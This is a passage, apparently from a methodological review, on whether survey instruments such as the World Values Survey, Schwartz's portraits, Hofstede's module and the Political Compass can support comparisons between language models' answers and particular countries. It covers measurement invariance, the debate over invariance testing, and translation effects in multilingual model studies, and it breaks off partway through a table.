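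The difference between metric and scalar invariance affects *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, which compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024. The study measured how far each respondent's answers to 47 questions, including the 21 portraits, were from a model's answers. The models were closer to richer, better-educated people and to people from more Western countries. Country of residence alone explained about as much of the variation in closeness as all 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income and religion.

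These distances depend on intercepts, so measurement differences may account for some of what the study attributes to country of residence. The tests cannot show how much. Equal loadings do support a comparison in which a researcher asks a model to play many respondents from each country, then checks whether age or schooling relates to tradition as strongly among the simulated people as among the real ones.

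### Hofstede's Values Survey Module

Hofstede's module measures each of its six dimensions with four questions, and combines the country averages in a formula. For individualism, the formula is

$$\mathrm{IDV} = 35(\bar{y}_{4} - \bar{y}_{1}) + 35(\bar{y}_{9} - \bar{y}_{6}) + \text{constant}$$

The four questions each ask people to rate the importance of a feature of an ideal job from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). Question 1 is about time for personal life, 4 about job security, 6 about interesting work, and 9 about having a job that family and friends respect. A country counts as individualist if its people care more about personal time and interesting work than about security and respect.

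Because the formula uses differences between answers, a habit that shifts all four answers equally cancels out, but a shift on a single question changes the score. If a translation moves the average answer about job security by 0.2 points, the country's score moves by 7 points on a scale that normally runs from about 0 to 100. If a model gives the same whole-number answer each time it is asked a question, choosing 3 instead of 2 on one question moves its score by 35 points.

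Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested three dimensions of the 2013 edition with 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. For *n* standardised questions with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar{r}}{1 + (n-1)\bar{r}}$$

By convention, a scale should reach 0.70. A scale with four questions needs an average correlation of 0.37 between them to do so. Gerlach and Eriksson used country averages because Hofstede designed the dimensions to describe countries. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

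| Dimension | Alpha across countries | Average correlation between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Countries that score high on one question about individualism are no more likely than others to score high on another. For power distance, which is the acceptance of unequal power, countries that score high on one question tend to score low on others. The questions within each set don't measure a common construct on which to compare countries, so testing for equal loadings or intercepts would be pointless.

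The evidence on individuals comes mainly from an older edition of the module. Spector, Cooper and Sparks (2001) gave the 1994 edition to samples from 23 nations and provinces. Among individuals, consistency was marginal for long-term orientation and individualism, and inadequate for power distance, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. When they averaged the answers within each sample, only long-term orientation was reasonably consistent. Hofstede replied that the module's country scores were known to be valid, so the scales had to be reliable, and that poorly matched samples might explain the result.

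Gerlach and Eriksson's data weaken both replies. Their new scores correlated with Hofstede's published ones at only 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence. Restricting the analysis to 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, a much more uniform group, raised no alpha above 0.37. The use of student samples doesn't obviously explain the low figures either, since an autonomy measure correlated at 0.65 with results from the World Values Survey's representative samples. Respondents with little work experience may still be a poor choice for questions about jobs and bosses.

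Two of the remaining dimensions, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity, also failed to replicate in *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*. Minkov and Kaasa (2021) consider them artefacts of the IBM data. Revised versions of individualism and long-term orientation replicated well, so the problem is more with this set of questions than with the idea that countries differ in individualism.

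Hofstede did not intend the module to be used the way most model studies use it. In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), he insists on matched samples, groups alike in every measurable respect except nationality. He criticises Fischer and Al-Issa, who gave the module to 329 Arab students at a university in the United Arab Emirates and were surprised that the results differed from the published scores for the Arabic-speaking region. Those scores came from 141 IBM employees in seven countries, interviewed between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede objected that the two groups differed in much more than nationality.

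A researcher who gives the module to a chatbot and looks up the country with the nearest published score makes a more extreme version of the same mistake, because a chatbot has no occupation or employer to match with those of the IBM staff. According to Hofstede, new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries, even when the scores change. A model study could therefore have one model answer as, say, a 30-year-old engineer in each country and compare the differences between its answers with the published differences. But Gerlach and Eriksson's weak correlations cast doubt on this too, because a change that raised or lowered all countries' scores equally would not have weakened them. Running the module in several languages adds another risk, because the official *VSM 2013* page publishes translations from other researchers "without quality control".

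### What each instrument can support

Any of these questionnaires can be used to test forecasts of recorded answers. The last column below concerns the more demanding claim that a model's values are closer to one country's than to another's.

| Instrument | Highest level usually supported | Comparison with a model that it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural map | None worldwide; some comparability among a few Western post-industrial countries | Very large differences in distance, but no ranking of neighbouring countries |
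| Emancipative values index | None | None as a single score |
| Choice questions in the World Values Survey | Approximate scalar, except in several Muslim-majority countries | Broad order of countries, with homosexuality reported separately |
| Gender questions in the World Values Survey | Partial metric | Single statements, if the gap exceeds any plausible shift |
| Schwartz's 21 portraits in the European Social Survey | Metric, for seven values | How values relate to age or schooling; averages only in subsets of countries that pass the scalar test |
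| Schwartz's portraits in the World Values Survey | Untestable for each value, with about one item per value | Single portraits, if the gap exceeds any plausible shift |
| Hofstede's module, 2013 edition | None for the three dimensions tested | None based on its country scores |

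## The dispute over whether failed tests rule out country comparisons

Countries that score higher on Welzel's index of emancipative values also tend to be more democratic. Sokolov puts the correlation at 0.83 across 58 countries, even though the index fails the weakest test of invariance. Defenders of the index think the correlation matters more than the failed test. If they are right, researchers could keep using the World Values Survey to study models much as they do now.

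### The case against strict testing

The dispute began when Alemán and Woods reported that the survey's value scales were mostly not comparable worldwide. In response, Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, called for a "paradigm shift" from testing invariance to judging a scale by its external linkages, meaning how closely its country averages follow facts from outside the questionnaire. According to Sokolov, they report that their value measures explain 60% to 80% of the variation in several dozen indicators of economic development, cultural heritage and institutional performance. Scales that recorded only noise could not explain this much variation. The data cover some 100 countries with more than 90% of the world's population.

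They also think that weak correlations between individuals are irrelevant. The choice and voice parts of the index correlate at only 0.22 between individuals but at 0.62 between countries. In their view, culture exists mainly in groups, and random errors hide it in individual answers. Rudnev (2016) disagreed in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, having found so much non-invariance in a related index that the models would not converge. Welzel (2016) replied in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* that demanding internal coherence leads scholars to reject measures with important links to the outside world.

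Averaging removes random errors, but not those that all of a country's respondents share. To see how much shared errors could matter, Sokolov simulated 100,000 people with two attitudes that correlate at 0.25 and sorted them at random into 100 countries. Each country then received a bias on each attitude, and the two biases tended to go in the same direction. The correlation between country averages rose to 0.55, not far from the 0.62 found in real data. But the simulated countries' true averages differed only by chance, so they varied less than the biases did. Real countries differ much more. With biases a quarter as large, the correlation rose by only about a fifth.

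Sokolov also sees a conflict between the appeal to groups and the theory behind the index. Welzel and Inglehart argue that prosperity changes what individuals want, and that those individuals bring about democratisation by acting on those wants. To test this explanation, researchers need to measure individuals' values in the same way in each country.

Welzel and Inglehart also point out that the index becomes more coherent as societies become more educated and technologically advanced, which they take as a sign that it measures a real product of modernisation. But its internal consistency stays at or below 0.65 even in the most developed countries, and the usual minimum is 0.70. The pattern may also mean that surveys work less well in poorer countries. That would be a problem for model studies, because the populations that appear farthest from a model would be the ones with the least reliable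 data.

### Indices defined by their parts

The second defence is that factor analysis is the wrong test for this kind of index. Factor analysis assumes a reflective index, in which a construct causes people's answers. The questions should therefore correlate, and one could replace another. In a formative index, the parts make up the construct. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption. A researcher can add up the units of alcohol people drink as beer, wine and spirits, and the total is correct whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine.

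Welzel and Inglehart consider emancipative values formative, meaning that a population's score is its total support for autonomy, choice, equality and voice, even if different people support each of them. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, object that Welzel and his co-authors give too few theoretical reasons for this view. Sokolov challenges it with a thought experiment. If the survey dropped one of the four parts, researchers could probably still estimate a country's score from the other three, which suggests that all four express something deeper. This is weak evidence, because one could also estimate a country's wine consumption from its beer consumption if the two happened to correlate.

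A more serious problem is that the parts of a formative index must still be comparable. If "a glass of beer" means half a litre in one country and a quarter of a litre in another, the totals are not comparable, and no correlation between beer and wine will reveal it. The same applies to survey questions. With weights $w_j$, a country's score on a formative index is

$$I_c = \sum_j w_j\,\bar{y}_{jc} = \sum_j w_j\,(\tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\bar{\eta}_{jc})$$

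Each question now has its own attitude $\eta_j$ but still has its own intercept. With twelve equally weighted questions, a fault in one intercept changes the index by a twelfth of the fault's size, while a fault shared by all twelve changes it by the full amount. If the index is called formative, the usual test for these faults no longer applies, but the faults remain, and there is no good substitute test. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, describes the available tests as somewhat self-contradictory because they imitate the configural, metric and scalar levels designed for reflective measures.

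### Answers that bunch at the end of a scale

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, added an arithmetic argument. When a country's average is close to the end of a scale, its answers have little room to vary, which limits how strongly two questions can correlate. Suppose that, in yes-or-no questions, 50% of people in one country approve of abortion and 60% approve of divorce. The correlation between the two answers can be as high as 0.82. In a second country, where only 5% approve of abortion and 30% approve of divorce, it cannot exceed 0.35. A test would show the questions correlating less strongly in the second country, even if everyone there understood them perfectly. Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed test is not evidence that cultures understand the questions differently. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, support this with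 a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration.

Meuleman and colleagues reply that factor models for ordered answers already handle this problem, because they relate the continuous responses behind the answers rather than the answers themselves. Sokolov used such a method to test the full index, treating nine of its twelve questions as ordered categories. The index still failed, so bunching cannot be the whole explanation.

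It may explain more of the trouble with the choice questions. Sokolov's Bayesian test treated their ten-point answers as continuous and normally distributed, although in most countries the answers cluster at 1, or at 1, 5 and 10. The homosexuality question had an unusually low loading in several Muslim-majority countries, which could partly result from answers bunching at the bottom of the scale.

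Even where Welzel and colleagues are right about the cause, the distance between a model's answer and a country's average remains a problem. About nine in ten Jordanians chose 1 on homosexuality, so most of them could become less tolerant without changing the average. Two populations with nearly everyone at 1 would be equally far from GPT-4o's answer of 10, however much their attitudes differed. The respondents may have understood the question, but one point at the bottom of the scale does not represent the same difference in attitude as one point in the middle.

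### What a correlation with outside facts can prove

Meuleman and colleagues mainly object that checking a scale against outside facts already assumes its scores are comparable. They give two examples in which ignoring unequal measurement substantially distorts the conclusions. An invented case with five countries shows how this can happen. Answers run from 1 to 5, and something about the measurement lowers them in poor countries and raises them in rich ones. As before, the equated mean is what a country would record without this shift.

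| Country | Development | Shift | Equated mean, case 1 | Recorded mean, case 1 | Equated mean, case 2 | Recorded mean, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2 | −0.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Q | −1 | −0.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| S | 1 | +0.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| T | 2 | +0.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

In case 1, values are unrelated to development, and the correlation between the equated means and development is zero. The recorded means still correlate with development at 0.92, so they seem to explain 85% of its variation. A language model that answers 3.6 is 0.2 points from rich country T and 1.0 from poor country P on the recorded means. It is 0.4 points from each on the equated means, so its apparent closeness to T comes entirely from measurement.

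In case 2, values really rise with development, and the correlation is 1 with or without the shift, but the shift still changes distances. A model that answers 4.0 matches T exactly on the equated means but is closer to S on the recorded means.

The same distortion could affect the link Atari and colleagues found between a nation's human development and GPT's similarity to that nation. In case 1, the model's closeness to the recorded means correlates with development at 0.94, but its closeness to the equated means has no correlation with development.

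Case 1, though, requires a very large error of 1.2 points on a five-point scale between the poorest and richest countries. Sokolov could make only one real correction, and it was much smaller. Across 58 countries, average support for choice correlated at −0.499 with people's willingness to fight for their country, and at −0.443 after Sokolov adjusted the choice scores for unequal measurement. This suggests that most such correlations would remain after a correction, although choice is the best-measured part of the index, and correlations with the other parts may weaken more.

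A second group of critics, Fischer, Karl and colleagues, agree that relying narrowly on factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, they argue that biased measures can also produce the correlations a theory predicts. They support this with earlier research on intelligence and response styles, two simulations and the choice questions.

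An index can also predict an outcome well without showing how each of its parts relates to that outcome. Choice alone correlates with democracy at 0.81, almost as strongly as the full index, while voice and autonomy reach only 0.58 and 0.57. In a regression, choice and equality together explain 66% of the variation in democracy, compared with 69% for the full index. The index's correlation with democracy therefore gives little evidence of whether the autonomy and voice questions are sound. Sokolov also simulated an outcome that depended positively on two constructs and negatively on a third. A simple sum of all the items predicted the outcome reasonably well, but the result did not show that one construct had a negative effect.

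External correlations support a rough ordering of countries. If two variables are roughly normally distributed and one explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the other, a random pair of countries will rank in the same order on both 78% to 85% of the time. This makes it plausible that a country near the top of the index is more emancipative than one near the bottom, but it is little help in ordering countries with similar scores.

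Measuring how far a model is from each country requires more than ranking the countries correctly. Adding the same amount to every country's score, or doubling all the scores, leaves every correlation unchanged but can change which country is closest to the model. Score levels also vary more between surveys than the order of countries does. In *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, the order of countries on social liberalism is fairly stable, but Icelanders in the national election study were 0.78 standard deviations away from Icelanders in the European Social Survey. A model could look close to Iceland or far from it depending on which survey a researcher used.

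### Comparing countries without invariance

Robitzsch and Lüdtke argued separately in 2023, on statistical grounds, that two countries can still be compared when intercepts are unequal. The difference between the countries then depends on the question, but an average difference still exists, much as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. A researcher only has to say how much each question counts toward that average. Bratt also quotes their warning that invariance testing "should not replace the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence".

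In the earlier three-item example, country B's recorded means were 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 points lower than country A's, which averages 0.6 if all three items count equally. Partial invariance and alignment would discount the third item, but that item might capture a real part of the construct that the other two miss. Discounting different items in different countries can also lead a researcher to compare Poland with Germany on one set of questions and Poland with Austria on another.

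Researchers can then treat the disagreement between items as uncertainty. If the three items are a random sample of those the researchers might have asked, the average difference of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.2, however many people answered. With so few items, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.5. If a language model's average answer is above both countries' means, the interval for its regional gap is the same, and this comparison alone would not show that the model is closer to A.

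This argument justifies saying, for example, that "the model's answers to these three questions are closer to those recorded in A", but not that the model's values are closer to A's. In the example, the third item differed because of a harsh translation, and the average includes that error even though it is well defined.

Funder and Gardiner criticised the debate in 2024, and Bratt quotes them as calling its prohibitive tone "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". They worry that researchers who collect data in several countries face demands that researchers who survey only their own campus do not. They also doubt that factor scores should be the standard for judging simple averages. Factor scores depend on the particular data set, and a simpler measure may hold up better in new samples. These are good reasons not to ban comparisons, but they don't make a measured distance more accurate.

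Bratt compared simple country averages with aligned scores, using questions on trust from eleven rounds of the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Scalar invariance failed, but the two sets of scores still correlated at between 0.994 and 0.999 for trust in other people, and between 0.983 and 0.998 for trust in political institutions. However, the simple averages gave too precise an impression, because countries' confidence intervals overlapped less often than with aligned scores.

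Even a correlation of 0.983 leaves a typical error in a country's position of about 0.18 standard deviations of the country scores. For the choice questions in the World Values Survey, the correlation between raw and corrected averages fell as low as 0.817, which implies a discrepancy of about 0.58. So Bratt's result supports using simple averages for trust within Europe, but not for values worldwide. The comparison also cannot reveal errors that affect all the trust questions alike, because aligned scores contain those errors too.

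Bratt also looked for such an error. In the tenth round, during the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries replaced interviews with questionnaires that people completed themselves. Bratt used this change to check whether invariance tests detect a known fault, expecting reported trust to drop in those countries because respondents no longer had an interviewer to impress. Bratt concludes that a scale can pass the tests and still not be comparable across countries.

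The dispute has since spread to psychology. Kusano, Napier and Jost argued in 2025 that invariance is rarely an appropriate requirement for comparative research. Sterner and Goretzko replied in a 2026 commentary that ignoring non-invariance has real consequences for comparability. Yang and Ma cite both.

### Scoring a language model on a country index

One can calculate an emancipative values score from a model's answers, but whether the score means anything depends on which defence of the index one accepts. Welzel and Inglehart say that their indices capture patterns that arise mainly, and sometimes only, in groups. A model that answers once as itself is not a group. It also has no birth rate or form of government, so the correlations that support the index for countries do not apply to it. Welzel and Inglehart's argument supports comparisons between countries but gives no reason to place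 a model on the same scale.

A further problem with a formative index is that very different answers can produce the same score. Suppose that each of the four parts runs from 0 to 1. A model that scores 1 on choice and equality and 0 on autonomy and voice gets 0.5 overall, the same as a country that scores 0.5 on every part. The distance between them on the index is zero, although they differ by 0.5 on every part. Sokolov's analysis of democracy shows that the parts are not interchangeable in practice, so researchers should report a model's distance on each part separately.

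Sokolov suggests reading the index instead as a measure of how far answers fall short of a fixed ideal, a free and equal society. Because that ideal is the same for everyone, a model can have a score too, which would describe how liberal its answers are. Comparing that score with a country's still requires that the country's recorded answers reflect its people's attitudes on the same scale.

The group-level defence fits better when a model simulates a population. A researcher can have the model answer as a thousand Jordanians of different ages and education levels and compute the index from their average answers. Whether the index is formative or reflective, the recorded score is the right target for a forecast. A claim about the simulated population's values would still need comparable questions.

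## Checking translation and the language in which a model is asked

A survey question is comparable across countries only if it means the same thing in every translation. In 2001, 99% of Vietnamese respondents to the World Values Survey seemed to favour military rule, but the question in their questionnaire was about the role of the army. Studies of models add a second source of error, because the model is often given a different text from the one respondents answered, often in a different language. Either error can change how close a model's answers appear to a country's.

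### How survey teams translate a questionnaire

International surveys usually start from a master questionnaire in English. Pew Research Center works this way, and for a survey in India in 2019 and 2020 its interviewers used 17 languages. The guidelines by Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) recommend a team procedure, with the European Social Survey as their model:

1. Translation: two or more people translate the English master independently of each other.
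2. Review: the translators meet survey specialists, compare the drafts question by question and agree on a version.
3. Adjudication: a person with final responsibility settles open points and approves the version for testing.
4. Pretesting: interviewers try the questionnaire on a small group, and the team revises what people misunderstand.
5. Documentation: at every stage the team records its decisions, so that later users can see where a translation departs from the master and why.

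Older surveys often relied on back-translation, in which a second translator translates the questionnaire back into English and someone compares the result with the original. The guidelines no longer recommend it. One weakness is that a translation can use obscure words and still translate back into English correctly. A European Social Survey team translated "herbal remedies" as "phytotherapie", a technical term. An independent assessor judged this correct, although most respondents probably did not know the word.

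A team can still miss simple mistakes. The University of Michigan, which hosts the guidelines, reports that one country translated "wealthy" as "healthy", and that other countries with the same language copied the mistake when they compared drafts. In surveys of self-rated health from four countries, translators translated the answer option "fair" inconsistently, which changed the distribution of answers by moving a threshold in the model for ordered answers.

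Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010), in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, looked for the overall effect of translation in the second and third rounds of the European Social Survey. Schwartz's 21 value portraits were more comparable between countries that share a language than between other countries. This suggests that translation causes part of the failure of invariance, although countries that share a language, such as Germany and Austria, often have much else in common.

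### Errors in the World Values Survey

In a 2014 article on the political science website Good Authority, the sociologist Charles Kurzman checked the questionnaire wording behind some improbable results on "having the army rule". The table gives his English translations of the wording and the share of respondents who approved.

| Country | Earlier wording | Approved | Later wording | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
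| Vietnam | The role of the military (2001) | 99% | Not found (2006) | About a third |
| Iran | Strong government (2000) | Five sixths | Military government (2007) | About a third |
| Albania | Having military rules (1998) | Five sixths | Having a military regime (2002) | One eighth |
| Indonesia | Having clear rules concerning the armed forces (2001) | 96% | The same without "clear" (2006) | 95% |
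| Jordan | Army rule (2001) | 59% | Army rule (2007) | 74% |

A language model that calls army rule bad would agree with 1% of Vietnamese respondents in 2001 and about two thirds in 2006. A better translation is the most likely explanation for the change, but Kurzman could not find the later Vietnamese questionnaire to confirm it. The evidence is stronger for Iran and Albania, where both versions of the question are available and approval of army rule dropped when the wording changed.

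The 2001 Vietnamese questionnaire had the same fault in all four questions about political systems. Approval of a strong leader who can ignore parliament fell from 99% to 9% by 2006, and approval of decisions by experts fell from 98% to 33%, while approval of democracy stayed above 90%. A method such as alignment, which relies on most items being sound, could not have corrected this.

Mistranslation can also distort a trend within one country. In Peru, the share of respondents who named unselfishness as an important quality for children to learn rose from 16% in 1996 to 50% five years later. The first questionnaire used a phrase about thinking of others and altruism, while the second used the word "solidaridad".

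Kurzman looked for extreme figures and sudden jumps, so his examples cannot show how common such errors are. His search would miss a bad translation that produces an ordinary percentage or stays the same in every wave. Errors also don't always favour the researchers' theory. Inglehart and Welzel had reported a weak correlation that ran against their argument about self-expression values, and noted that it existed only because of Vietnam.

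### When a correct translation means different things

The standard trust question, one of the ten measures behind the cultural map, asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. In *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?*, Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) examined whom respondents have in mind when they hear "most people". They used newer World Values Survey questions that ask separately about in-groups, such as family and neighbours, and out-groups, such as strangers and foreigners, and estimated which of these answers were associated with the answer to the standard question.

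In 41 of 51 countries, respondents asked whether they trust "most people" mainly took the phrase to mean out-groups, as the question intends. But the phrase covered a much narrower range of people in Confucian countries and a wider one in rich countries, and adjusting for this greatly changed some countries' places in the trust ranking. *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius* (2015), with data on up to 44,845 people in 36 countries, also found a narrower range in collectivist cultures.

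Suppose that in each of two countries 60% of people trust their neighbours and 30% trust strangers. If "most people" makes respondents think of neighbours in the first country and strangers in the second, the survey will record 60% trust in the first and 30% in the second. A model that answers "most people can be trusted" will look closer to the first country, though the two populations trust the same people equally. The translation is already correct, so improving it will not help, and researchers need the additional questions about particular groups.

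### Which text the model reads

A study of models can use any of three versions of a survey question: the English master, the wording in the local questionnaire that respondents answered, or a new translation made for the model. The choice determines how the model's task differs from the respondents'.

| Text given to the model | Difference from what respondents read |
|---|---|
| English master | Language, and any change of meaning in the local questionnaire |
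| New machine translation | Any change of meaning in either translation |
| Local questionnaire, adapted as a prompt | Added instructions and changes in format |
| Local questionnaire, word for word | Little, apart from show cards and the interviewer |

Tao and colleagues gave their models the English master questionnaire, so a model placed far from Jordan had not been given the question in the wording that Jordanians answered. Asking in the local language removes the difference in language but may add a difference in wording if the researcher uses a new translation. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reviewed 16 earlier multilingual studies. Seven used machine translation, with automatic checks or a manual check of a sample, and only one had first-language speakers correct the whole text.

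Even official translations of a survey question can differ noticeably in meaning. In English, the World Values Survey question is whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the German version is about intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one is about sex outside a formal or marital relationship. The Arabic wording therefore covers sex between unmarried partners who have been together for ten years, while the German wording does not. A model's answer to the English question should differ somewhat from the answers of both German and Arabic respondents, even if the model shares their views.

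### Five models on the Political Compass

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested how much a model's measured political position depends on language and translation. It used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Of the questionnaire's 62 statements, 18 count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social one.

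GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large each completed the questionnaire four times in each of its official English, Spanish and French versions. The models had no assigned political identity and responded to each statement in a separate conversation, choosing one of four levels of agreement. This produced 3,711 usable answers.

The results were broadly stable across the three languages. All five models were left of centre in each language, and 14 of the 15 positions were libertarian. The exception was GPT-3.5 in French, which moved from −5.65 to −0.87 on the economic axis and from −3.87 to 0.31 on the social axis.

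The ranking of the models was much less stable. Five models form ten pairs. Compared with English, Spanish reversed the order of four pairs on each axis, while French reversed four on the economic axis and five on the social one. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average, so the English ranking was almost no help in predicting the other two. This is partly because the models scored close together. In English, the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of one another on the economic axis, so their order there is essentially chance. But the four economic reversals in Spanish were less trivial, since they all involved Mistral Large, which was the least left-wing model in English and the most left-wing in Spanish.

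To find out whether the official translations were responsible, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. They also reworded the official version in each language by translating it into German and back. The table shows how far each model's economic position moved from English to the other language, with positive numbers for moves to the right. In the third and sixth columns of figures, both texts are the reworded versions.

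| Model | Spanish, official | Spanish, new | Spanish, reworded | French, official | French, new | French, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 | −0.94 | −1.92 | −2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 | +0.31 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 | −1.31 | −1.75 | −1.53 |

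The new translations gave much the same shifts as the official ones. Across the five models, the two sets of shifts correlated at 0.94 for Spanish and above 0.98 for French on the economic axis. GPT-3.5's large shifts inflate these figures, but without that model the correlations are still 0.79 and 0.85. An audit of the Spanish version found ten statements that had changed in meaning, but they accounted for only 17% of the total item-level movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social one. Leaving them out did not change the direction of any shift that had held up when the researchers resampled the statements.

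Rewording had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 no longer shifted in Spanish, and the other four models all shifted left by at least a point. Much of this may come from changes in the English answers. Rewording moved four models' English positions to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, whereas the official Spanish version had moved the five models by only 0.8 points on average in either direction. These English answers came from separate sessions, so wording may not explain all of the movement, but a change of phrasing can clearly produce a difference at least as large as a one-point gap between languages.

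Results also varied by language on a second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, but in a different pattern. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large moved to the left in Spanish, and GPT-3.5 did not move to the right. Only Mistral Large moved clearly to the left in Spanish on both official questionnaires. The study is therefore good evidence that a model's score in one language does not hold in another, but little evidence that a given language shifts models in a particular direction.

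### Why other studies find larger or smaller effects

In 2025, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin reported a larger role for language. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the three researchers gave the Political Compass to fifteen models in 33 languages and also told the models to answer as citizens of 50 countries. Changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as far as changing the nationality. All the questionnaires were machine translations, so some of that spread may come from translation errors, which are more likely in languages with little training text. But Gurgurov and colleagues also found differences when they used official translations in fourteen languages, so translation errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

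Weeber, Ceron and Padó, in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), found almost no differences between models' answers in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They used 239 statements from voting advice applications, which help voters compare their views with those of parties. Answers differed on a few policy issues; for example, models supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When they trained the models towards a political position with English text alone, answers in the other four languages moved almost as far as those in English.

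Levy Yeyati and colleagues also used English, Spanish and French, so the choice of languages cannot explain why their result differs from this one. The difference may come from the choice of models, because Weeber and colleagues kept only the six of fifteen models that passed their robustness criteria. This screening would have removed models that respond erratically to changes in the prompt, and those models may also respond erratically to a change of language. Statements about specific policies may also be less open to interpretation than those in the Political Compass, and shifts in opposite directions offset each other in averages over 239 statements.

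*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) shows how much an average can hide. It tested whether ten small open models assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, using 362 English items and their machine translations into seven languages. A score of 0.5 means no preference. Rewording the English items typically changed a model's average score by 0.008. Translating them into Spanish lowered the average by 0.007, no more than the change from rewording, while translating them into Hindi lowered it by 0.030.

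Single items changed much more. A model's score on an English item correlated at 0.48 with its score on the reworded item, but at only 0.23 with its score on the translated one. Translation errors explain little of this, since the correlation was still only 0.27 for translations that another model had judged faithful. The Hindi scores were not simply erratic either, since rewording within Hindi gave a correlation of 0.84. Stereotypes are not survey values, and sentence probabilities are not directly comparable between languages. But agreement scores could hide a similar problem, since a model could be equally close to a country on average in two languages while giving different answers in each. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) also traced instability in translated knowledge tests to particular items.

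### Asking in the language of the respondents

If the mismatch between English prompts and local questionnaires produced the Western tilt, asking models in local languages should reduce it. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested this by asking ten models 39 questions from the World Values Survey and the 24 questions in Hofstede's module. It covered 11 languages, each paired with one country or, for Arabic, a group of countries. The researchers adapted official translations where these existed, and first-language speakers checked the prompts. The final dataset has 332,640 answers.

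The language of the questions changed the models' answers, but the models remained closest to the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Since Japan is among them, "Western" is only a rough label for the tilt, at least in a sample of 11 countries. Telling a model to answer as, for example, a Turkish person brought it closer to Turkish respondents than asking in Turkish did. Doing both was no better than giving the instruction in English.

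Asking in another language can also change which questions a model answers. When the prompt asked for a human's perspective without naming a nationality, GPT-4 gave a usable answer 91% of the time in English and 36% in Persian. Comparing average scores between the two languages would then partly compare answers to different questions. The researchers dropped a question for a given model and language only if none of the 12 attempts produced a usable answer.

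Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, matched the texts more closely. They gave GPT-4o-mini 13 questions about whether actions such as tax evasion, divorce or political violence are justifiable, in the exact wording of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Where interviewers had shown the answer scale on a card, they added the scale's numbers to the text. The model answered each question ten times in every language used for fieldwork. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of interviews in each language, so German answers make up 70% of Switzerland's score, French answers 25% and Italian answers 5%.

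The model's answers were still closest to those of English-speaking and Western European countries. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex stayed near typical Western values whatever the language. It condemned bribery, tax evasion and similar offences almost everywhere, and more strongly than most populations do. Its answers on political violence differed more between countries than people's do, perhaps because the translated terms suggest different degrees of violence.

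A mismatch between texts therefore cannot by itself explain the tilt, at least for this model and these questions. People and models may still react differently to the same faulty wording. The study also uses one set of model answers per language, so GPT-4o-mini has the same values for Jordan, Egypt and Morocco, and any difference in how close it is to these countries comes from the human data. Vicario and colleagues did not compare their results with answers to the English master, so they cannot tell whether matching the texts reduced the tilt.

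### A crossed design

To separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation, a researcher can give the model four versions of a question. Two are the English master and a new translation of it into the respondents' language. The other two are the question that respondents answered, in its original wording, and a translation of it back into English. The table applies this to the Vietnamese question of 2001, with invented model answers on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good).

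| Content | In English | In Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Having the army rule | 1.3 (master) | 1.5 (new translation) |
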